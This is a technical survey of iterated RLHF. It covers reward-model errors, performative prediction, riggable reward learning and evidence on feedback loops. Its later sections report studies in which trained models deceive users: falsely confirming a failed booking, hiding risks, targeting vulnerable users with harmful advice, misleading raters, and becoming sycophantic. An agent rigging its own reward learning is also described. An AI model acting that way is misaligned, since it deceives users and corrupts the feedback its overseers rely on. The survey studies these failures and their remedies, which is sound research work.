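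More data would not correct this error, because the fit already includes the full explanations that occasionally appear, and they have almost no influence on it. If the reward model instead had a separate score for each answer, unlimited data would include enough of these explanations to correct it, even at η = 5.

A policy of this kind is a distribution over responses, not a single action as in Fudenberg and colleagues' theorems. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes the corresponding equilibrium as a distribution over states and actions, with beliefs that minimise the prediction error weighted by that distribution. The two resting points above are equilibria in this sense if the KL penalty is counted as part of the payoff.

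Adding old data can free the trapped policy. If the developer fits w to the trapped policy's comparisons and an equal number of comparisons between reference responses, the result is w = 0.41, which leads to the good resting point. The old batch dominates the fit because about 98% of the trapped policy's pairs compare an answer with itself. Reweighting the old batch to resemble the current policy, as Ackermann and colleagues propose, would remove this advantage, so the most on-policy fit is not always the most useful one when the reward model is misspecified.

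#### Capacity, memory and foresight

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, found a similar result in simulation. Their policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, where the true reward was a narrow peak. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on only the latest 50 samples. The policy first moved toward the peak but then failed to reach it. Enlarging the layers to 256 units or keeping every past sample largely removed the problem, but increasing the number of recent samples kept from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

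They attribute the failure to a policy that exploits the reward model's overestimates and produces feedback that reinforces them. This seems to contradict the rule that overrated responses get corrected. The capacity result suggests that both can be true, because a small reward model can lower one score only by distorting others, so the error moves to other responses and the policy shifts toward them.

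Their remedy is to make the policy account for its effect on the next reward model, which in control terms is a dual effect. In the simplest version, the policy maximises

r(y) − γ (r(y) − r\*(y)) ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where ∇r(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the correction. The added term penalises responses that the reward model overrates and favours those that it underrates, especially where one more training step would change the score a lot.

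Foresight could help when the labels are numbers, because a least-squares fit with an intercept has an average error of zero on its own training data. After retraining, the policy's average score therefore equals its average true reward, so maximising one maximises the other. Comparisons do not guarantee this, because they determine only differences in reward.

The correction uses the true reward, which nobody has outside a simulation, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate it from how scores changed between two versions of the reward model. With a one-billion-parameter language model, the version that used a simulated annotator's true scores beat standard iterated RLHF in 63% of decided comparisons on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, and the version that used the estimate won 55%.

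### Does repeated retraining settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change the data on which their developers later retrain them. A bank that predicts a default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears when the developer deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining then repeats the step

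θ_{t+1} = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges if

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit. β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. γ is the loss's minimum curvature, not the correction strength of the previous formula. Retraining settles if the data change little in response to the model, relative to how sharply the loss singles out a best model. Each round multiplies the distance from the final point by at most εβ/γ, so if this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. Retraining can fail for any ratio above the condition's limit.

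Gauthier and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF resembles this setting because the policy shapes the reward model's data. For an optimal policy, a small change in a response's score changes its probability in proportion to η, so strong optimisation raises ε. The theorem requires curvature for every data point, but the loss from a single comparison is flat in all directions but one, so the curvature has to come from a penalty on the size of the weights. With a penalty that adds 0.01 and β near 1, ε must stay below about 0.01, a severe restriction. The condition also implies a single resting point, so it has to fail in the length example at η = 5. In that example, shifting the weight by 0.01 near w = −0.37 shifts the next fit by about 0.02.

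#### Stable is not the same as optimal

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same model, and optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about. The two differ in a coin example, where a feature X is +1 or −1, an outcome occurs with probability ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, and the model predicts that probability as ½ + θX. Retraining follows θ_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2θ_t and settles at θ = 0.25. The optimal value is θ = 0.33, because a larger θ makes the outcome easier to predict, but retraining doesn't reach it because each round fits the model as if the data were fixed.

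For losses with strong curvature and bounded sensitivity to the data, the stable and optimal points differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. That bound can be too loose to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the only stable point can be the worst one. For instance, let the loss be θ²/2 − zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let z equal 0.75θ. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each time and converges to 0. But the loss on the model's own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the general rule that neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

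RLHF adds a further gap because both definitions concern how well a model predicts, while a reward model is meant to produce good responses. A reward model could predict well on its own data merely by leading the policy to pairs that are easy to judge.

#### Loops that keep moving

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can quickly become unstable when the data change abruptly with the parameters. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, every outcome is 0 if the parameter θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining switches θ between 1 and 0 forever. A strongly optimised policy comes close to this kind of abrupt change, because a small change in scores can change its most likely response.

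*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports swings in true performance during online RLHF in small simulated environments. In one, an agent waters tomatoes and earns true reward only on its first visit to each plant. After 1,800 comparisons, the data contained many pairs in which more visits to tomatoes were better. The learned reward function rewarded every visit, and the agent stayed at one plant. True performance fell after some batches of new preferences and recovered after later ones.

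Preferences themselves can also prevent the loop from settling. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse identity preference optimisation, which fits a policy to the win rates of responses without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. For a fixed set of opponents μ, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(η × y's win rate against μ).

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. If the opponents all come from a policy that always gives A, the new policy at η = 10 gives C 98% of the time. The next policy favours B, and the one after that favours A again. At η = 3, the same loop settles on giving each response a third of the time. Chen, He and colleagues prove that such oscillations can occur when updates are aggressive and sampling is mostly on-policy.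 With strongly ordered preferences, the same settings can instead make the policy collapse onto a few responses.

### Errors that every label repeats

Even a flexible reward model and a varied policy cannot repair a bias that annotators share. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, but for the reward r\* + b, where b is a bonus for sounding confident. The fitted reward then converges to r\* + b. For a nearly even pair compared n times, the mean squared error of the estimated gap is approximately

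b² + 4/n.

More labels shrink only the second term.

Suppose a correct but hedged answer is 0.3 points better than a confident wrong one, but annotators give confidence an extra 0.5 points. They then judge the hedged answer to be 0.2 points worse. With 100 comparisons, the estimated difference has a root mean squared error of 0.54 and a 16% chance of ranking the hedged answer first by luck. With 10,000 comparisons, the error is still 0.50, and the chance of the right ranking is practically zero. All the reward models in an ensemble would rank the wrong answer first, so an uncertainty bonus would not trigger more comparisons of this pair. At η = 20, optimisation then multiplies the odds of the confident wrong answer over the hedged one by e⁴, or about 55.

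Random mistakes are less harmful. If annotators had no bias but answered backwards 20% of the time, they would pick the hedged answer 54% of the time instead of 57%. The estimated gap would be too small, but its sign would be right.

Casper and colleagues list evidence that evaluators' mistakes are often not random. In one study of summaries, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors. Different evaluators can also make correlated mistakes, which hiring more evaluators does not average away. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) recounts an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models learned through RLHF to exploit such weaknesses, for example by fabricating evidence.

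Comparisons can mislead even when the evaluator has no preference for style. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an action of type A always has a value of 1, which the evaluator recognises. An action of type B has a value of 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise sees a value of 0. The evaluator therefore chooses A 60% of the time, and the fitted reward is 0.4 higher for A than for B, however many labels are collected.

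#### Self-fulfilling bias

A related problem arises when something the learner cannot see affects both the data and the outcome. Li, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider a choice between a safe option that pays 1 and a risky one that pays αv plus noise, where v is an observed feature between 0 and 1. An unobserved factor makes the noise depend on v. The learner estimates α by least squares and takes the risky option whenever v exceeds 1/α̂. It therefore sees the risky payoff only for those values of v, and in the long run the estimate satisfies

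α̂ = α + Cov(v, noise | v > 1/α̂) / Var(v | v > 1/α̂).

The estimate appears on both sides of the equation, so each limit produces data that support it. In the simulation, the true α was 15, and ordinary regression on a complete sample would have given 17. Most of the 500 simulated learners ended near 2 or 10. A learner who settles at 2 takes the risky option only when v exceeds 0.5, although that option is better from 0.067 upwards, so the learner chooses wrongly 43% of the time. For any finite list of values, some form of noise makes exactly those values the possible limits.

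Ordinary exploration can correct incomplete learning but not this bias, because choosing the risky option at random more often adds data in which the hidden factor is still correlated with v. Li, Luo and Zhang instead use instrumental variables, which shift v for reasons unrelated to the hidden factor. Their algorithm starts with random choices, then follows a fixed rule to stabilise the statistics, and then updates its estimate continuously. Its regret grows as log T.

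An analogous problem would arise in RLHF if a reward model could measure length but not accuracy, and longer answers tended to be more accurate. The model would attribute the effect of accuracy to length, by an amount that depends on which answers the policy gives. More samples from any policy would mix the two effects in the same way. Researchers could isolate the effect of length by lengthening randomly chosen answers without changing their content and having annotators compare the two versions.

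### Which errors need more than on-policy data?

The table assumes that annotators keep labelling pairs from the latest policy and that the developer refits the reward model each round.

| Type of error | Do on-policy data correct it? | What else would? |
|---|---|---|
| Overrated response | Yes, usually within a round or two | Nothing more, if the developer also keeps old comparisons |
| Underrated response | Slowly when η is small, hardly ever when it is large | Responses from the reference policy, or a bonus for uncertainty |
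| Reward model too simple | No, the error moves as the policy moves | A larger reward model |
| Policy and reward model that confirm each other | No, fresh data support both | Comparisons from other policies, a different starting point, weaker optimisation |
| Retraining that oscillates | No, each batch undoes the last | Weaker optimisation, all past data |
| Preferences that form a cycle | No, no reward function fits them | Weaker optimisation, a fixed set of opponents |
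| Bias that raters share | No, more labels only make the wrong estimate more precise | Raters with better tools or expertise, checks against known answers |
| Hidden cause of both a feature and the label | No, and random exploration does not help either | Randomised edits to that feature, or other instrumental variables |

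## What changes when the policy can influence the feedback itself?

So far, we have assumed that the policy determines which responses people compare but not how they judge them. A real policy may affect both. A response can persuade the person who rates it, and long use of a model may change what people want from it.

In control terms, the input then alters the sensor or the parameter. If the input in the model y = θu + e also disturbs the sensor, the measurement becomes y = (θ + b)u + e. As with a consistent rater bias, more excitation makes the estimate of θ + b more precise but doesn't separate θ from b. A policy that learns to persuade can also make b larger.

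Now suppose that the sensor is accurate but each input shifts the parameter, so that θ′ = θ + 0.01u. A hundred inputs of 1 raise θ by a full unit. A good estimator tracks θ throughout and every estimate is correct, but the controller has partly created the value it identifies. (The dual effect is different, because it changes how much the controller knows about θ and not θ itself.)

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

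Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. A reward-learning process ρ gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ), where h is the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R(h),

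where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The reward function that the agent ends up with therefore grades the whole history, including the actions that led the agent to learn that function.

In the main example, a child asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts the reward function R_B, which yields 10. If the parent says "doctor", the child adopts R_D, which yields only 1 because it is harder to satisfy. The type of learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

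| The child's belief | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same under every policy. The process in the first row fails this test because the child picks a reward function by picking a parent.

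Uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires that facts about the world settle the reward function and that the agent's actions only supply evidence about those facts:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over possible worlds μ.

This is ordinary Bayesian learning. The second row fails the condition because, in worlds where the parents disagree, asking the mother makes one career correct and asking the father makes the other correct.

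Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show why the weaker condition is not enough. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent normally earns its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps them earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

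#### Giving up reward under every candidate

Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother now subtracts 1 point under both reward functions. Asking the father is then better under both, since it earns 10 points instead of 9 under R_B and 1 instead of 0 under R_D. The child still asks the mother, because it will then adopt R_B and count 9 points, whereas asking the father would lead it to adopt R_D and count 1.

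Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that every riggable process can lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions. Relabelling changes the reward function attached to each outcome but keeps the structure of the learning. So not every riggable agent sacrifices reward, but the structure of its learning doesn't rule it out.

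Agents trained on a small grid showed two other problems. Reaching the money was worth 10 points under R_B, reaching a stethoscope was worth 1 under R_D, and each move subtracted 0.1. When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the agent walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent avoided them. Without an answer it gave each reward function a weight of ½, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. Its score under R_D was −0.1, when it could have been 0.9. Unlike a learner caught in incomplete learning, this agent could predict the answer, and it scored higher by its own measure if it never heard it.

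#### The counterfactual remedy

Any reward-learning process can be made uninfluenceable by setting the agent's goal to the reward function it would have learned under some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the reward function itself. An agent told to maximise what the envelope contained an hour ago, or what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, cannot change that reward function. In the last case, the agent can still write a message in the envelope, but the message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

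On the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct reward function was whatever she would say. The counterfactual agent scored 9.9 and 0.9 in the two cases above, and averaged 5.0 when the four combinations of answers were equally likely. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer. It averaged 5.2 by its own count, but only 2.45 by the reward function the mother would have given.

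The remedy works only if designers choose the right default in advance and the agent can infer what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which humans can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a serious problem for iterated RLHF, whose purpose is to let people revise the reward as they see what the policy does. A partial analogue of the remedy would be to collect some labels from raters who have never used the trained policy. This would guard against gradual changes in raters' taste, but a single persuasive response could still mislead the new raters.

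### Does RLHF plan through its own reward learning?

The agent in these results has to predict how its actions will change the reward function it learns. Ordinary RLHF doesn't require this of the policy. In round k, the developer optimises the policy against a frozen reward model r_k, and the objective leaves out the effect of a response on r_{k+1}, so a response gets no extra reward for making raters more generous next month. Certainty equivalence leads to too little exploration, but it has the advantage of not rewarding the policy for influencing later feedback. Gauthier and colleagues propose making the policy account for its effect on the next reward model, which would weaken this protection if the correction used a poor estimate of the true reward.

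Freezing the reward model does not remove every incentive to manipulate, though. If raters approve of persuasive wrong answers, r_k scores them highly, and the policy can get those high scores within a single response. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, liken RLHF for language models to an objective that uses the person's final state of mind to evaluate everything that came before, including whatever produced that state. Under this objective, manipulation can be optimal even when the policy is optimized over a horizon of only one step.

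#### Selection without planning

Influence across rounds can also arise through selection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Defecting raises the present reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1, so always defecting earns −½ per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. The researchers trained each agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect, and without selection the agents almost always did.

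They then trained many agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations now often cooperated, although no agent's training objective included future reward. Agents that happened to cooperate had better starting conditions when they were scored, so the selection step copied them. In a simulated news service where recommendations changed readers' interests, the same selection step improved accuracy but also made those interests drift faster and further.

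Developers add a similar outer loop when they choose between model versions by users' reactions. Suppose an honest version gets 60% approval every week, while a flattering one starts at 58% and gains a point each week as users come to enjoy flattery. The honest version would win a one-week trial by 2 points, but the flattering one would win an eight-week trial with an average of 61.5%, even if it was trained only to maximise reward on single responses.

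Krueger and colleagues tried moving agents between copies of the environment so that no agent benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation. For a chat product, the nearest equivalent would be to assign each user a random model version for each conversation.

#### Shorter horizons and refitting

Making the policy short-sighted can discourage some kinds of influence but encourage others. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first such recommendation at −100, but once he believes the theories he rates each further one at +100. Influencing him yields a net gain only from the third step, so a system that plans one or two steps ahead has no incentive to start. Clickbait, however, wins a click now and loses trust later, so a short horizon encourages it and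 a longer one can reveal that loss.

Refitting the reward model doesn't undo a change like Bob's, because he now sincerely prefers conspiracy content. Fresh labels would reflect the new preference, and the reward model would predict them accurately. In this shifted-parameter case, identification succeeds, but the original Bob might still have rejected the outcome.

### What happens when models train on approval?

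In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a loop close to iterated RLHF. In each iteration, simulated users gave a thumbs up or down to conversations with the latest version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the researchers then trained the model on those ratings without a separate reward model. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

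Harmful behavior appeared within a few iterations. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that it had made the booking, since they could not see the error. This made their feedback inaccurate. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the researchers designed the experiment so that those who tried it rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which changed the state of the users giving the feedback. The researchers admit that this second setup is unrealistic.

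They also varied how many users rewarded harmful advice in therapy-style conversations. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. This would barely affect an average over all users, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

Neither of the two remedies tested was reliable. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped more and stopped the false booking confirmations. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

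#### Evidence from human raters

The best-known human study is weaker evidence than it first appears. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long story, and ten minutes to check each computer program. After RLHF, the share of outputs they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 30% to 48%. For wrong answers to the story questions, it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

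Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the reward models for the story questions never received the story. The policy received such a short extract that about 87% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, so persuasion was almost the only thing it could learn. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text in one of the settings and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and the reward model's score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, in which roughly a third of the problems were cut off. The original experiment therefore shows that RLHF can teach persuasion when the reward can't track the truth, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens in a properly built system.

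In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests against its untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with one training method and to 5.5% with the other, which was more successful on average. Llama still won more contests, so winning approval doesn't always require more deception. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

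#### Evidence from products

Meta has tested a reward of this kind on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages did. The researchers added the reward model's score to rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared the resulting models on at least a million prompts each.

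| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily optimised model began to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. The two models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In control terms, the policy had learned to create the conditions that produce high sensor readings.

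In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the influence of the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new model, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt that something was off. The update also included several other changes, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

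Other evidence suggests that the ratings themselves can favour such behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations flagged as potentially disempowering, such as those where the user might come to regret relying on the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses.

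Most of this evidence concerns weaknesses evaluators already had. None of these experiments measured whether real people's preferences changed over successive rounds of training and then fed back into the reward model, so the argument that this happens still rests on theory and simulation.

### Why an assistant might protect its feedback

An agent that treats the reward as a fixed unknown has a reason not to manipulate its raters, because changing what they say doesn't change the reward and only destroys evidence about it. This is the idea behind assistance games, in which a person knows the reward, the assistant doesn't, and both aim to maximise it.

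Suppose R_B and R_D are equally likely to be the true reward function. Under R_B, becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and under R_D, becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1. The wrong career gives 0 in both cases. An honest rater names the right career 95% of the time, while a manipulated rater always says banker.

| What grades the agent | Honest rater | Manipulated rater |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward function | 5.2 | 5.0 |
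| Whatever the rater says | 5.5 | 10 |

The first agent prefers honest feedback and the second prefers manipulation. But the first agent's preference is slight, and it disappears if the honest rater is right less than about 91% of the time. Below that accuracy, banking is the better choice whatever the rater says, so the agent gains nothing from an honest label. The same agent would also ruin the label in exchange for a small benefit.

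The argument also requires the assistant to know how its behavior affects the labels. In the earlier example, response B is either 2 points better than A or 2 points worse, and the rater choosing B raises the probability that B is better from 50% to 88%. If B contains flattery that adds 2 points to its apparent reward, the correct probability is only 66%, and the expected information from the label falls from 0.47 to 0.26 bits. An assistant that models this effect has a reason to leave out the flattery. The standard Bradley–Terry model has no term for the effect, so a learner using it would still compute 88% and give the flattered rater's choice too much weight.

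Ordinary RLHF also lacks the belief over reward functions that makes honest feedback valuable. To create the protective incentive, developers would have to build in that uncertainty and a model of persuasion. Armstrong and colleagues similarly warn that an uninfluenceable process needs a lot of careful specification in advance.

Changing preferences are a harder problem because there may be no fixed reward to learn. If the assistant treats Bob's first preferences as the truth, it will resist changes he makes for good reasons, but if it uses his latest ones, it has an incentive to shape them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no assistant, and in Bob's case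 only doing nothing passes.

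## Does repeated retraining of the reward model work in practice?

In most experiments since 2017, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output has worked better than training it once. The size of the benefit depends on which old comparisons the developer keeps and which checkpoint each round's policy starts from. The most careful evidence on those choices comes from small models and simulated annotators. Developers of large deployed systems change too many things at once to isolate the effect of retraining.

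### Early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their method in which the reward model learned only from comparisons of clips collected at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behavior. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips may have included enough examples of losing points but too few of scoring them.

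Results for language models were more mixed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared labeling only the starting model's output (offline) with continuing to label the current policy's output during training (online). Online labels made no real difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. With 5,000 labels each, judges preferred the offline model 50% and 48% of the time. The story policies stayed within about 10 nats of the starting model, so labels on that model's output probably gave the reward model most of the information it needed. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, judges preferred the online model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles.

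Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to run the loop continuously, because labelling, reward modelling and policy training all ran at once and a bug in any of them broke the whole run. Quality control also lagged behind training, so by the time the researchers identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The best summarisation policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet judges preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts. The researchers suspect that annotators mainly checked for copying, because that is quick, and that the online setup kept the researchers from noticing. Fresh labels did not correct the annotators' faulty judgements. Ziegler and colleagues recommended iterated RLHF instead, which collects labels in batches and freezes the reward model while the policy trains.

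Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the best-controlled early test with human raters. The online models had won earlier tests, but with about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the starting models, and the other used about 15,000 each from the starting models, rejection sampling and online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Since a third of the mixture was old data, the test supports adding fresh comparisons to old ones but does not show whether fresh ones alone would do as well.

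### Four rounds against a known reward

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic study of the full loop. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the gold reward. In each round, they collected one comparison for each of 1,000 instructions and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and measured the gold reward on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

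They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The latest round's, all rounds', or a sample from every round that keeps the total at one round's size |
| Which reward the policy maximises | The latest reward model's, the mean or minimum over all rounds' models, or that of a single model with averaged weights |
| Where the policy starts | The supervised model, the previous policy, or a point between the previous round's starting and final weights |

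Each round's KL penalty was measured from the policy that started the round, so carrying the policy forward also moved the reference policy. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001 (η = 10,000), so the number of PPO steps limited the policy's change far more than the penalty did. At that η, the guarantees for greedy sampling are useless.

Retraining worked, though some overoptimisation remained after four rounds. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. When the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, the gold reward stayed positive at those distances by the fourth round, however the researchers combined the data. The gap between the learned reward and the gold reward narrowed from round to round, but gains flattened after about three rounds.

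Keeping all the comparisons gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, combining them worked less well than keeping all the comparisons. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum over the models from all rounds worked much better, and by the fourth round both came close to keeping all the comparisons.

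The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust option, but it discards what the previous policy learned and so limits how far optimisation can go. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted, with the same rule for sampling comparisons, improved every time. Starting from intermediate weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds still did not recover.

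Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of scores, because two reward models can agree on average and still differ in the upper tail that optimisation exploits. They rescaled both sets of scores to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. When they kept all the data, in every round this distance fell at first and then rose again as the policy moved far from the supervised model. But the measure doesn't account for which response got which score, so a reward model that exactly reversed the gold ranking would get a perfect result whenever the gold scores were symmetric around their mean.

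#### A reading in terms of excitation and forgetting

The following interpretation uses control vocabulary, which Wolf and colleagues do not, and assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features, which theirs was not. Hₖ denotes the information matrix of round k's comparisons.

| Comparisons kept after four rounds | Labels | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | H₄ |
| Sample from every round | 1,000 | (H₁ + H₂ + H₃ + H₄)/4 on average |
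| All | 4,000 | H₁ + H₂ + H₃ + H₄ |

Keeping all the data gives at least as much information in every direction as either alternative. It gives four times as much as the sample, which halves the standard errors.

Comparing the sample with the latest round is more informative, because both have 1,000 labels but only the sample includes variation that the newest policy no longer produces. The sample did only slightly better, and the gap should have been clear if forgetting were the main problem. Most of the advantage of keeping all the data therefore seems to come from having more labels, which is also how Wolf and colleagues explain it. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, although their models were different.

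Restarting the policy should make old comparisons more useful. Each new policy starts out producing ordinary responses like those from the first round, so the reward model has to score those correctly as well as the ones the last policy produced at the end of its training.

At least three explanations fit the results for policies carried forward. A narrow policy produces pairs of responses that carry little information, so the reward model's errors persist. Even a corrected reward model may not bring back good responses that the policy no longer samples. The penalty also holds the policy near its overoptimised starting point, though at this strength it can't have much effect. An experiment that continued from the old policy but drew some of the pairs from the supervised model would help to separate the first two explanations. If the reward model improved and the policy still didn't, uninformative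 pairs were not the main obstacle.

#### What the study leaves open

All the models were tiny by current standards, and each round used only a thousand labels. The simulated annotator had one fixed set of preferences, so the experiments did not include annotators who disagreed, changed their minds or were misled by persuasive answers. Every configuration used plain sampling. Nobody has shown how much an uncertainty bonus would reduce the remaining overoptimisation in this setup, or whether the gains would still flatten after three rounds.

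A later experiment suggests that the recipe can be slow to remove a bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies biases that RLHF amplifies, and one of its tests used settings close to Wolf and colleagues' best ones. Each new round added 2,560 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4.1 ranked. The researchers kept all earlier data and restarted the policy from the initial model. The share of biased responses still rose quickly during training in each of the first three rounds, and more slowly in the fourth. The effect largely disappeared only in the fifth round, when the policy's win rate also improved less.

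The paper attributes the change to the preference data becoming less biased. Keeping all the data may have delayed this, since old comparisons that favour the bias keep their full weight until new ones outnumber them. A developer who knows which comparisons are at fault could remove or relabel them and still keep the good data.

### How many labels should each update wait for?

If a developer collects too few labels for how far training moves the policy, optimisation reaches responses that nobody has compared, as in Wolf and colleagues' first round. A developer can also collect too many labels on one policy's responses. For an evenly matched pair of responses, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons cuts the standard error of the reward gap only from 0.063 to 0.045. The second thousand comparisons would often be more useful on the next policy's responses.

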